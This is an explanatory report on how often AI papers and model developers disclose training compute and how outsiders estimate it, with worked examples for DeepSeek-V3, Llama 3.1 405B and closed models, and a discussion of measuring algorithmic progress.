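Of these conferences, CVPR has written the best questions about the work behind a final run, but the answers do little for the reader of a particular paper. Reviewers never see the forms, and CVPR publishes only combined results and deletes the link between form and paper six months after the conference. This secrecy may well make authors more candid, and it suits the aim of learning how much compute research uses across the field.

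### How often research papers give the figures

Hao and colleagues ran the largest count. They gathered 34,828 papers that the eight conferences had accepted between 2022 and 2024, and used keywords in the title or abstract to pick out those on foundation models. After adding some rejected ICLR papers and removing duplicates, they had 6,517. They then used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to search each paper for hardware details. It found the number of GPUs in 16.5% of the papers and the type in 24.2%.

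These percentages are rough, since the same paper elsewhere gives nearly identical ones, 16.8% and 24.7%, for GPU type and GPU memory. They also make reporting look worse than it is. Only 13.3% of the papers dealt mainly with pretraining, while almost half studied how trained models run. Researchers can do some of that work without their own GPUs, for example by sending questions to a company's model over the internet.

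In the survey that accompanied the count, Hao and colleagues avoided this problem by asking authors what they had used. They received answers from 229 first authors about 312 papers and compared them with the published text.

| Figure | Papers whose authors could supply it | Of these, papers that left it out | Share left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of GPUs | 288 | 172 | 60% |
| Type of GPU | 292 | 141 | 48% |
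| GPU-hours | 281 | 249 | 89% |

(The paper's text describes 172, 141 and 249 as the numbers of papers that contained each figure. Its own percentages work only if they are the numbers that lacked it, so the table reads them that way.)

Authors who leave out a figure usually know it. Nine out of ten could state their GPU-hours when asked, but only about one in nine of those had put them in the paper. Chip-hours are also the figure readers most need, because they can't work out a total from the type and number of chips alone. The authors were volunteers who received a $20 gift card, and they may keep better records than most. That could inflate the share who knew their figures, but it hardly explains why they had left them out.

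Published figures are often incomplete as well. Hao and colleagues could compare the number of GPUs in the text with the number in the survey for 140 papers. The two matched for 54 papers, while the survey number was higher for 65 and lower for 21. Some respondents explained that they used the extra GPUs for experiments they later dropped. Others had used several clusters and described only the one that ran most of the experiments. Neither practice is dishonest, but a reader who treats the published number as the project's total will often underestimate how many GPUs it used.

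Hao and colleagues report that conferences with a compulsory compute question tend to have higher reporting rates. The question may be the cause, but conferences also attract different kinds of papers, and a conference whose papers include more training experiments would have more hardware to report even without the question.

A later count found a much higher figure. In *Position*, a paper arguing for routine carbon reporting, Chiu examined 1,000 papers from ICML 2025 and found that 57.3% gave some information on compute, 9.0% gave energy figures and 5.9% gave carbon emissions. The share giving all three is 1.8% in Chiu's text but 1.4% in the accompanying chart. Chiu's headline gives 1.8% as the share of papers reporting carbon emissions, but that figure should be 5.9%.

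Chiu presents the 57.3% as a large improvement on NeurIPS 2019, where an earlier study found compute information in 17 of 100 randomly chosen papers. However, close to half of those papers gave their run time and type of hardware, according to the summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* (2020). If Chiu counted hardware type as compute information, the fair baseline would be nearer 50%, and most of the improvement would disappear. Different definitions probably also explain much of the gap between 57.3% and Hao and colleagues' 16.5%, since many more papers mention a GPU than give the number used. Differences between the conferences and years could explain some of the rest.

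The low rate of carbon reporting matters because readers cannot work out emissions from compute alone. Chiu estimates that the same 1,000 GPU-hours emit about 6 kg of carbon dioxide in Quebec and 195 kg in Australia, because the power stations differ. For readers to judge emissions, a paper therefore needs to state the energy used and the location of the data centre as well as the eleven items above.

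### How often model developers give them

Readers care more about training compute when developers are reporting on their own models. Islam and Zaman audited the documentation of 41 model releases from 17 families, up to August 2026. Anyone can download the parameters of all 41, and for 14 the developers also released the training code and either the data or enough information to rebuild it. The researchers applied 24 indicators from the Transparency Index, restricted to pretraining. GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, made a first pass through the documents, and both researchers then checked every decision.

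| Indicator | Releases credited, out of 41 |
|---|---|
| Amount of training data | 37 |
| Type and number of chips | 19 |
| Provider of the compute | 17 |
| Share of data by subject or type of website | 3 |
| Share of data by language | 2 |
| Training compute | 2 |
| Training time, with chip-hours | 2 |
| Train-test overlap | 0 |

The two releases that earned credit for training compute are OLMo 2, from a family whose developers publish their data and code, and Cerebras-GPT. None of the 27 releases with open parameters but little else earned that credit. Those 27 met an average of 5.2 of the 24 indicators, compared with 16.1 for the 14 more open releases. Islam and Zaman point out that part of this difference follows from the definitions, because releasing code and data earns points and also puts a model in the more open group.

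Newer releases were no better documented than older ones. Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of neighbouring releases from the same families. The score fell in 11 pairs, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. They counted 38 losses and 28 gains on individual indicators, including ten losses and six gains on compute indicators. The Chinese company DeepSeek scored 6 points for each of its first three releases, then 5, 4 and 3 for the next three. An unchanged score can also hide changes in what was disclosed. OLMo 2 and its successor OLMo 3 both scored 17, but OLMo 3 lost the points for training compute, provider and the models it derives from, and gained points for web crawling, subject shares and hardware.

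A loss in this audit means that a newer model's documentation fails a requirement that its predecessor's documentation met. It does not show that the developer withdrew information or meant to hide it. Islam and Zaman recorded a loss if a developer reused the same data without saying so, since a reader could not have known. The sample also leans towards well-documented models, because a release normally needed a technical report to qualify. The second researcher checked the first one's records instead of scoring afresh, so the audit does not measure how often two people would have agreed.

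All 41 are open models. The Transparency Index covers 13 companies, including those with the most capable closed models, and disclosure is worse among them. Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed the compute of their final training runs, and only they disclosed the compute including experiments. Five of the 13 gave the amount of training data, nine named their compute provider and none reported train-test overlap adequately.

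The average score in the Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but much of the drop could come from changes in the Index itself rather than a decline in openness. The researchers replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, kept only nine unchanged and made several of the others stricter. The set of companies changed too. In 2024, all the companies scored had submitted their own reports, sometimes with figures they had never published before. In 2025, only seven did so, and the researchers compiled the other six reports from public documents. Mistral, a French developer whose score fell by 37 points, had submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025.

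Individual cases are better evidence of a decline. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that its training took 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP and between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours. It disclosed neither figure in 2025, although it remained one of the three highest scorers. Changes in the indicators cannot explain the missing figures.

### Why strict scoring undercounts partial disclosure

These audits score a release or company one or zero on each indicator, and an incomplete answer scores zero. For example, the report on Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, gives a pretraining budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and the number of GPU-hours. Islam and Zaman still awarded no point for training compute, because the indicator also requires an explanation of how Meta measured or estimated the total, which the report does not give.

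The same model scored zero for overlap. Meta had searched its training data for matching runs of eight tokens and published results for its main benchmarks, but the indicator requires results for every capability test in the report. The model also scored zero on subject shares, although Meta published a mix of about 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in other languages. Even the full statement for the invented model above would not earn a point, because it gives no shares by language.

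So "two out of 41" counts only complete answers. Islam and Zaman note that some other reports gave GPU-hours or compute budgets, which someone could use, but without enough detail to qualify. They do not say how many, so readers cannot work out from their paper how many developers published a usable figure.

There is a case for strictness, because without the counting method a reader cannot tell whether Meta's figure of 3.8 × 10^25 includes repeated calculations, which can raise the total by up to a third. A researcher comparing two training methods that differ by 20% needs to know this, but a forecaster whose other estimates may be wrong by a factor of 30 can use Meta's figure as it stands. A score with three levels (no figure, a usable figure, a complete answer) would serve both.

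Some of the rules err by giving points too easily. Islam and Zaman grouped models of different sizes that shared a report, and gave the group a point if any model in it met the requirement. A developer that states it used no licensed data can earn the point for naming its licensed sources. In the Transparency Index, a company can earn a point for a figure it does not have, such as the energy used in a rented data centre, by naming the firm that has it.

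For open models, the missing compute totals matter less than the audit scores suggest. Anyone can count the parameters, and 37 of the 41 releases give the amount of training data, so a reader can usually estimate the total compute. For most closed models, both numbers are missing, and an outsider has to start from whatever the company has revealed about its chips.

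## Estimating training compute when a paper does not state it

An outsider can estimate training compute by counting operations or by counting hardware. The first method uses the numbers of parameters and tokens to calculate how much arithmetic training required. The second uses the number of chips, their speed and their running time to calculate how much arithmetic they did. When a paper gives enough detail, using both methods helps catch large mistakes, which usually make the two estimates disagree.

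### Counting operations

The usual formula is

C = 6ND

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens processed in training. The 6 comes from what a chip has to do for one parameter and one token.

Nearly all the parameters are weights. In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, the chip multiplies each weight by an incoming number and adds the product to a running total. That is two operations, or 2 FLOP, per weight.

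In the backward pass, the training program starts from the error in the prediction and works back through the layers, doing two calculations at each weight. It multiplies the weight by the error signal from the layer above and adds the product to a total, which becomes the error signal for the layer below. It also multiplies the error signal by the weight's input from the forward pass and adds that product to a second total, which determines how far to adjust the weight. Each calculation takes 2 FLOP, so the backward pass takes 4 FLOP per weight.

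Suppose a weight is 0.5, its input is 3 and the error signal is 0.2. The forward pass computes 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The backward pass computes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 to pass to the layer below and 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 to adjust the weight. Each of these three multiplications is followed by an addition, which makes six operations. Updating the weight takes a few more, but this happens only once per batch, and a batch in a large run holds millions of tokens, so the extra compute per token is negligible.

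If the program repeats the whole forward pass to save memory, the chips do 8 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6. In a mixture-of-experts model, N has to be the number of active parameters.

Fine-tuning is another exception, because researchers often add a small set of new weights to an existing model and train only those. Each existing, frozen weight still takes 2 FLOP in the forward pass and usually 2 more to pass the error signal back, for a total of 4, but none for updating the weight itself. *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026), a study of the emissions from training 5,227 popular open models, uses a formula that gives between 1.2 and 3 FLOP per frozen weight. The low end cannot be right, because the forward pass alone takes 2.

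A paper that omits the token count may still give the number of training steps. Multiplying the steps by the sequences per step and the tokens per sequence gives the token count, D. For example, 500,000 steps of 1,000 sequences, each 4,000 tokens long, make 2 trillion tokens. Papers often state the batch size per chip, which the reader must multiply by the number of chips. The result can also be wrong if the batch size changed during training. For DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the batch grew from 3,072 to 15,360 sequences early in training.

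### When attention adds to the count

The formula leaves out attention's comparisons between tokens, which involve no weights. Ye, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models*, trained models on brain scans and published a full count that includes them. In a layer of the usual proportions, their forward pass over n tokens takes

24nd² + 4n²d

where d is the model's width, the number of values it uses to represent each token. The first term is the work done with weights and the second is the comparisons. Dividing the second by the first gives n/(6d), the share that attention adds to the 6ND figure.

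Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384, and Meta pretrained it mostly on sequences of 8,192 tokens. Attention therefore adds about 8%, or 4% if the software skips comparisons with later tokens, which a language model never uses. On sequences of 131,072 tokens, the longest the model accepts, attention would add 133% without this skipping. The smallest model in the brain-scan study has a width of 128 and takes inputs of up to 505 tokens, so attention adds 66% on the longest inputs.

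As a rule of thumb, attention adds less than a sixth if the sequences are no longer than the model is wide. The rule fails for unusual designs, such as some of the mixtures of experts that Wan, Han and colleagues tested. In DeepSeek-V3, a less extreme case, the published dimensions imply that attention adds about 14%, even though the sequences were shorter than the model's width for most of training.

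### Counting hardware

The second formula is

C = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, a data page built on Epoch AI's database, gives 30,000 H100 chips running for 45 days as an example of the detail a reader might find. That is 1.17 × 10^11 chip-seconds. The chips would perform 1.15 × 10^26 FLOP at the H100's full 16-bit speed, or 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation.

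Utilisation is the hardest input to estimate, because papers that omit total compute often omit it too. In this example, the usual range of 30 to 50% gives 3.5 to 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Older chips tend to have lower utilisation. Wang and colleagues assume 45% for the H100, 35% for its predecessor, the A100, and 25% for the still older V100.

Mixtures of experts also run further below the chip's peak speed, because the chips spend more time passing data to one another. Wang and colleagues cite measurements by Meta on A100s, where an ordinary model ran at 160 trillion FLOP per second per chip (51% of peak) and a mixture of experts at 115 trillion (37%). To allow for this, the emissions study multiplies its estimates for mixtures of experts by 1.5. That makes sense for energy, since chips draw power while they wait, but the factor does not belong in a FLOP count because waiting adds no arithmetic.

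Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has the information, because a hardware estimate usually requires a guess at utilisation. The hardware method is better if the paper gives a measured utilisation but no token count, or if the training has stages whose operations are hard to count. In reinforcement learning, for instance, a model may generate a lot of text that never appears in the stated training set.

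### DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, both ways

DeepSeek's technical report on V3 gives everything needed for both methods. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting operations gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Training took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. DeepSeek's H800s have the same peak 16-bit speed as the H100, and running at that speed throughout they would have done 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The estimate without attention, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, is 33% of that, which is an ordinary utilisation. Adding attention raises the estimate to about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP and the utilisation to 38%.

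Llama 3.1 405B is a good second test because Meta reports its training compute. The model has no experts, so all 405 billion parameters are active, and Meta pretrained it on 15.6 trillion tokens.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 405 billion |
| Tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
| Counting operations (6ND) | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
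| Chip-hours | 2.788 million (H800) | 30.84 million (H100) |
| The same hours at full 16-bit speed | 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Implied utilisation | 33% | 35% |
| Counting hardware, assuming 40% | 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP |

The operation count for Llama matches Meta's own figure of 3.8 × 10^25, but Meta may well have used the same shortcut, so the match is limited confirmation. The hardware row is a more independent check. An estimate based only on chip-hours that assumes 40% utilization would be about 16% too high for Llama and 21% too high for DeepSeek-V3, which is close enough for most purposes.

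Meta's engineers measured a utilisation of 38 to 43% while the run was going well. Applying that range to all 30.84 million chip-hours gives 4.2 to 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is too high. Chip-hours can include later stages of training and time lost to faults and restarts, and Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in one 54-day stretch. A utilisation measured during smooth running is therefore an upper limit on the average over the whole job.

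The token count and GPU hours for DeepSeek-V3 also cover different stages. The 14.8 trillion tokens cover only pretraining, which took 2.664 million of the hours. Training the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. Using only the pretraining hours raises the utilisation from 33 to 35%. The mismatch has little effect here because the later stages were so short. For a model that used half its compute for reinforcement learning, the same mismatch would halve the apparent utilisation.

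An easy mistake with DeepSeek-V3 is to use all 671 billion parameters in the estimate. That gives 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 18 times too high and would put the model well above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP when it is actually well below it. The chip-hours rule out this estimate, because it is six times what the chips could have done at full 16-bit speed. A reader who had only the parameter and token counts could not make this check.

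### What the $5.576 million covers

DeepSeek also estimates in its report that the run cost $5.576 million. This is the 2.788 million chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, so it gives no more information about compute than the hours do. DeepSeek says that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the purchase of the chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, which would have cost about $61 million at an assumed $30,000 each.

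In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and many news reports put its development cost at roughly $6 million. Commentators then compared that figure with American companies' total spending on AI. On 27 January, NVIDIA's shares fell by 17% as investors wondered whether AI would need so many chips.

The reports had the wrong model, but that mistake made little difference to the cost. DeepSeek later put the additional training for R1 at $294,000, also at $2 per chip-hour. The serious mistake was comparing the rental cost of one successful run with other companies' whole budgets. A fair comparison uses another final run at the same hourly price. Llama 3.1 405B's would cost about $62 million, or about 11 times as much as DeepSeek-V3's. The difference is impressive, but most of it comes from DeepSeek-V3 having 37 billion active parameters instead of 405 billion.

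### Mistakes in published figures

Chip makers count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, and Epoch AI does the same so that its figures match the chips' stated speeds. Some researchers count the pair as one, including Jones, Noutahi and colleagues (2026) in *Simplifying, Scaling, and Saturating Flow Matching for Cell Microscopy*, who warn that their figures are about half the true FLOP. They give 0.96 × 10^18 for PhenDiff, an earlier model that generates microscope images. Ye and colleagues count the pair as two and give 1.97 × 10^18 for the larger of the two brain-scan models they selected. Counted the same way, the two models used nearly equal compute, although the published figures differ by about a factor of two.

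The choice of convention does not affect comparisons within either paper. The best microscopy model used about 15 times as much compute as CellFlux, an earlier rival, under either convention. The hardware method does not always show which convention a paper used. Training the best microscopy model took about 500 H100-hours, which implies a utilisation of 7% if the printed compute figure is used and 13% if it is doubled. Either is possible for a small research run, so a reader could not have identified the convention without the warning.

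Counting software can also leave out part of the compute. In *Towards Reliable Scaling Laws for Tabular Foundation Models*, Hog, Mallik and colleagues (2026) trained more than 6,000 small models that make predictions from tables of data. They found that their counting tool, calflops, had omitted the comparisons in attention, and they recomputed the affected runs with their own formula.

The size of such an error depends on the model. A table with 1,200 rows, half of them labelled, and 17 columns is near the top of the range these researchers used in training. For a table of that size, by the corrected formula, a count without attention is 2.3 times too low for a model of width 64 and 11 times too low for one of width 8. The narrow models would therefore appear to have used much less compute than they did. An error that varies with width in this way changes the slope of a scaling-law curve,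 whereas counting each pair of operations once only shifts the whole curve sideways.

Labels in shared datasets can be wrong too. In *SLDBench v2*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected records of past training runs to test whether AI agents can discover scaling laws. In one dataset, of results for Portuguese-language models, a column called "cost_flops" held parameter counts. A unit check catches this error, because a chip does a billion FLOP in about a microsecond, which is far too short a time to train a model. On a chart, though, the column could look reasonable, since larger models tend to use more training compute.

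Another dataset had a training-compute column calculated as 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The figures may be good, but they add no information beyond those two counts, so they cannot be used to check either one. Meng and colleagues grade every compute figure by its origin: reported by the source, derived under documented assumptions, a stand-in such as the parameter count, or unavailable. Anyone who compiles figures from many papers would benefit from doing the same.

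Labelling is also a problem for the hardware method. Wang and colleagues give the A100's speed as 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP per second, but their main text says this is for TF32, a format for 32-bit work, while their appendix says it is for 16-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA's specification agrees with the appendix and gives half that speed for TF32. Using the main text's figure for a TF32 run would therefore give twice the true compute. The same appendix lists the H800 at 0.80 × 10^15 FLOP per second, which would raise DeepSeek-V3's calculated utilisation from 33% to 41%.

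The number format can also lead to a wrong estimate for DeepSeek-V3, because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak speed is twice as high as for 16-bit numbers. A reader who used the 8-bit peak and assumed 40% utilisation would get 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, about 2.4 times the operation count. NVIDIA also advertises some speeds that apply only when half the weights are zero in a regular pattern. Ordinary training does not meet that condition, so the correct peak is half the advertised one.

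The largest errors come from unreported repeat passes over the data. Ye and colleagues report that they had 63,401 brain recordings and that the two models they selected went through them 63 and 291 times. If they had given only the number of recordings, a reader who assumed a single pass would have underestimated the training compute by factors of 63 and 291.

Some papers do not report the number of passes. Jones and colleagues wanted the compute of IMPA, another earlier microscopy model, but its developers had published no training time, number of steps or batch size. They ran IMPA's code to measure the compute needed to process one image, then assumed that the training schedule was the same as CellFlux's. The result, 0.39 × 10^18 in their units, supports the claim that the new model used far more compute than IMPA, but because the schedule was assumed, it cannot support an exact ratio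 such as 300.

A parameter count alone is an even weaker basis for estimating training compute. Ye and colleagues list two versions of BrainLM, an earlier brain-scan model. The larger has 8.5 times as many parameters as the smaller but took about 250 times as much compute to train.

### How Epoch AI estimates closed models

For closed models, Epoch AI estimates training compute from whatever evidence it can find. Examples appear in its list of 33 models that it believed had taken at least 10^25 FLOP to train, which covers releases up to about mid-2025.

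Some models' training compute can be estimated from information about the hardware. The estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 is based on the type and number of chips and the length of the run. OpenAI never published these, but a widely reported leak described about 25,000 A100s running for 90 to 100 days, which gives that total at 33% utilisation. Epoch AI estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok-3 from the training time, the hardware available, and public statements by its developer xAI and by Elon Musk.

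When the cost of a training run is known, dividing it by the rental price of a chip-hour gives the number of chip-hours, which the hardware formula converts into training compute. Epoch AI estimated Mistral Large's training compute this way, using the rates of the cloud company Scaleway, and got 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

Compute estimates based on cost are imprecise because prices are usually vague and the uncertainties multiply. Suppose a run on H100s cost between $20 million and $60 million, a chip-hour cost between $1.50 and $3, and utilisation was between 30 and 50%. The compute could then be anywhere from 0.7 × 10^25 to 7 × 10^25 FLOP, a tenfold range from three fairly modest uncertainties. Epoch AI's range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is about as wide, at 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, and was derived from comments by Anthropic that suggested a cost of "a few tens of millions of dollars".

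A developer may also compare its model's training compute with that of another model. Inflection AI said that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI instead recorded 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, because the older and weaker Inflection-2 had already used that much. Both estimates involve some guesswork, and the first also carries over any error in the GPT-4 estimate.

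When there is nothing else to go on, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores:

1. It collects scores on several benchmarks, both for models whose compute it knows and for the model in question.
2. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating score to training compute. It uses only models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, because the closed models are probably efficient too.
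3. It reads off the compute that corresponds to the closed model's score on each curve.
4. It takes the median of these values.

Epoch AI used this method to estimate training compute of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Gemini 1.5 Pro. To test the method, Epoch AI left out models with known compute one at a time and estimated each from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. The method did well on Llama 3.1 405B, estimating 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP against a true 3.8 × 10^25. It did worse on DeepSeek-V2, estimating 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP against a true 1.0 × 10^24.

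The test probably overstates the method's accuracy, because it could only use models whose developers had disclosed enough to calculate the compute. Epoch AI gave no figure for o1 and o3, OpenAI's early reasoning models, because they reach high scores partly by using more compute when they answer. It also gave none for Gemini 2.0 Pro, because training methods had improved since the models on the curves came out, and the newer model's score would have made its compute look too large. Both problems have become more serious now that leading models routinely reason at length before answering.

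### How wide the errors are, and the case of GPT-6 Astra

Epoch AI gives each model in its database one of three confidence grades, each standing for a range that should contain the true value nine times out of ten. The last column below shows each range applied to the estimate of about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

| Grade | Typical evidence | Possible error | Range if applied to GPT-6 Astra |
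|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Technical details from the developer | Factor of 3 | 3 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^27 |
| Likely | A detailed leak, or the size of a known data centre | Factor of 10 | 9 × 10^25 to 9 × 10^27 |
| Speculative | The compute of models with similar abilities | Factor of 31 | 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^28 |

Our World in Data explains that the grade describes the least certain of a model's compute, parameter and data figures. A model with a solid compute figure and a guessed parameter count therefore gets a low grade, which can make the compute estimate look worse than it is. Readers who need one particular figure should check how Epoch AI obtained it.

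Our World in Data announced the GPT-6 Astra figure without giving the method or the grade. Whatever they are, the figure is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, since even the lowest value in the table is three times that threshold. The whole range is above California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP only if the estimate deserves the top grade. It is also uncertain whether GPT-6 Astra used more compute than Grok-3, since its estimate is only twice as high.

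Knowing what hardware was available can narrow the range a little. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each sustaining 10^15 FLOP per second, would take 109 days to do 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, which is a plausible length for a training run. The same cluster would take three and a half days to reach the lowest value in the table and more than nine years to reach the highest, though a million such chips could reach the highest in about eleven months. Someone who knew roughly how many chips OpenAI had, and for how long, could probably rule out the top of the range. This information would be less useful for ruling out the bottom, because a company can always use fewer chips than it has.

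About half of the 1,102 notable models have no training compute figure, so rankings can mislead. Our World in Data notes that the seven models with the highest estimates all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. Another company may be absent from the top because it used less compute, or because Epoch AI found too little information to make an estimate.

Estimating a trend from many models reduces only some of the errors. If one estimate is too high because of an inaccurate leak and another is too low because of a wrong guess at utilisation, the two errors will partly cancel. If Epoch AI overestimates compute for every recent model because methods have improved, adding more models does not remove the error.

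### Why estimates based on benchmarks cannot test whether compute predicts benchmarks

Epoch AI inferred the training compute of some models in its database from their benchmark scores. It assumed a curve relating compute to scores, then chose the compute that would put each model on or near that curve. If a researcher plots the database's compute figures against benchmark scores to see how well compute predicts scores, these models will make the relationship look tighter than it is, even if their true compute is quite different from the estimates.

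Inferring a model's training compute from its scores can hide gains in efficiency. DeepSeek-V2 was trained with 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, but its scores matched those of models trained with 4.6 × 10^24, making it 4.6 times more efficient than the curve predicts. If DeepSeek had not disclosed its compute, an estimate based on the scores would have placed the model near the curve and hidden this gain. Similar gains could be going unnoticed now in closed models, whose developers have the strongest reasons to look for them.

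Epoch AI's database records how each compute figure was found, with the labels "Reported", "Operation counting", "Hardware", "Cost" and "Benchmarks". Researchers studying how compute relates to capability should exclude every model labelled "Benchmarks", even when the estimate also uses other evidence, as with Gemini 1.0 Ultra, where it combines benchmark scores with hardware details. They should also look more closely at speculative estimates, whatever their label, because some are based on the compute of models with similar capabilities and are therefore circular too.

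Our World in Data's division into "reported" and "estimated" is too coarse for this purpose. The "estimated" group mixes operation counts, which are safe to use, with inferences from benchmarks. Our World in Data also labels a model "reported" even if the developer's own report was only one of several methods behind the figure.

Filtering leaves mostly open models and older closed ones, so a relationship found among them may not hold for the latest closed models. The smaller sample is still better because it can contradict the expected relationship, which the larger one cannot do.

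## Comparing results by the compute behind them

With compute figures that do not themselves come from test scores, a reader can compare two systems by how much compute each needed for the same result. The comparison takes four steps:

1. Fix the result. Name a test, a score and the conditions, such as 70% on a set of exam questions with one answer per question.
2. Find the compute each system needed to reach it. Two systems seldom land on exactly the same score, so this usually takes several models of each kind and a curve through their results.
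3. Divide the older system's compute by the newer one's.
4. State what was equal for both systems and what was not. Training data, tuning effort and compute per answer all belong here.

Gopher and Chinchilla show how much the fourth step matters. The two models used the same compute, and Chinchilla had the lower loss. How much compute Gopher's method would have needed to match Chinchilla depends on how that method is defined. If it means training on about one token per parameter, the corrected scaling law predicts that a model with about 1.5 times Gopher's parameters, trained on about 1.5 times as much text, would match Chinchilla at 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice Chinchilla's compute. If it means training on 300 billion tokens whatever the model's size, the law predicts that matching Chinchilla would take 2.2 trillion parameters and 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly seven times Chinchilla's compute. With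 the law's original, faulty constants, no number of parameters would be enough to match Chinchilla on 300 billion tokens.

### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

The ratio in step 3 is the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute the older method needs to match the newer one. If one team reached a score with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another team matched it two years later with 10^24 FLOP, the gain is eightfold. Spread evenly over the two years, that is about 2.8-fold a year (the square root of eight), so the compute needed halved every eight months.

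The second team's effective compute is its 10^24 FLOP multiplied by this gain, or 8 × 10^24 FLOP. If that team then trains a larger model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the effective compute is 4 × 10^25 FLOP. This assumes the gain is still eightfold at the larger scale, which is often not the case.

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) applied the measure to improvements that developers add after training. They estimated how much training compute a model without the improvement would need to match the score of a model with it. Often they could find only a lower bound. For instance, if an improved model trained with 10^23 FLOP beats a plain one trained with 5 × 10^23, the improvement is equivalent to at least a fivefold increase in training compute. They also warned that the estimate depends on the family of models,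 because additional compute increases capability more in some families than in others.

### The historical estimate: half the compute every eight months

The standard estimate for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered perplexity scores for more than 400 models on two collections of Wikipedia text and on Penn Treebank, an older test set. Their method also required each model's publication date, parameter count and number of training tokens, which they had for 231 of the models.

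They started from the Chinchilla scaling law and let each parameter and each token become more valuable with time:

effective N = N × e^(g(Y − Y0))

effective D = D × e^(h(Y − Y0))

Y is the year of publication, Y0 is a reference year, and g and h are yearly rates of progress estimated by the fit. Substituting these effective values for N and D in the scaling law gives a predicted loss for every model. Since compute is roughly 6ND, effective compute grows at the rate g + h. If better methods doubled both the value of a parameter and the value of a token every 16 months, effective compute would double every eight months.

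Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of this formula and compared how well each predicted the loss of models left out of the fit. In the version they preferred, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Pooling the ten best versions gave 7.8 months and a wider range, 1.5 to 17.6 months.

Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000-fold. The researchers call this extrapolation naive and point out that they did not observe a gain of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data. The uncertainty in the rate also compounds, so the total over the same period could be anywhere from about 270-fold at the slow end of the preferred version's range to about 50 million-fold at the fast end.

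Physical training compute grew about a millionfold over those years, so compute is the larger contributor even with the 22,000-fold figure. Larger models and datasets account for 60 to 95% of the improvement, and better methods for the rest, according to a separate calculation in the paper that averages each factor's contribution to the fall in perplexity.

The main weakness of the estimate is that most of the newer models in the data are also larger, so it is hard to separate methods that help at every size from those that help only in large models. The estimate also covers only pretraining, and it counts better data as a better method. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions behind such estimates could change them nearly tenfold.

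### Most of the gain may depend on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain by measuring the contributions of individual components. They changed one component of a small transformer at a time, such as the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the weights), and measured how much compute the altered model needed to reach a fixed loss. Most of these changes altered the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

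The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results, including the switch from the LSTM to its successor, the transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold gain, but all the changes together produced a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the savings reported in different papers is likely to overestimate the total for the same reason.

The larger gains appeared when the researchers varied the size of the models. They trained LSTMs and transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. To reach an easy target, a loss 3.4 above the irreducible minimum, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach a harder target, 2.5 above the minimum, it needed 29 times as much. Extending the two trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model's training compute in 2023, gives the following breakdown.

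| Change | Gain at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352-fold |
| From an older rule for dividing compute between parameters and data to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold |
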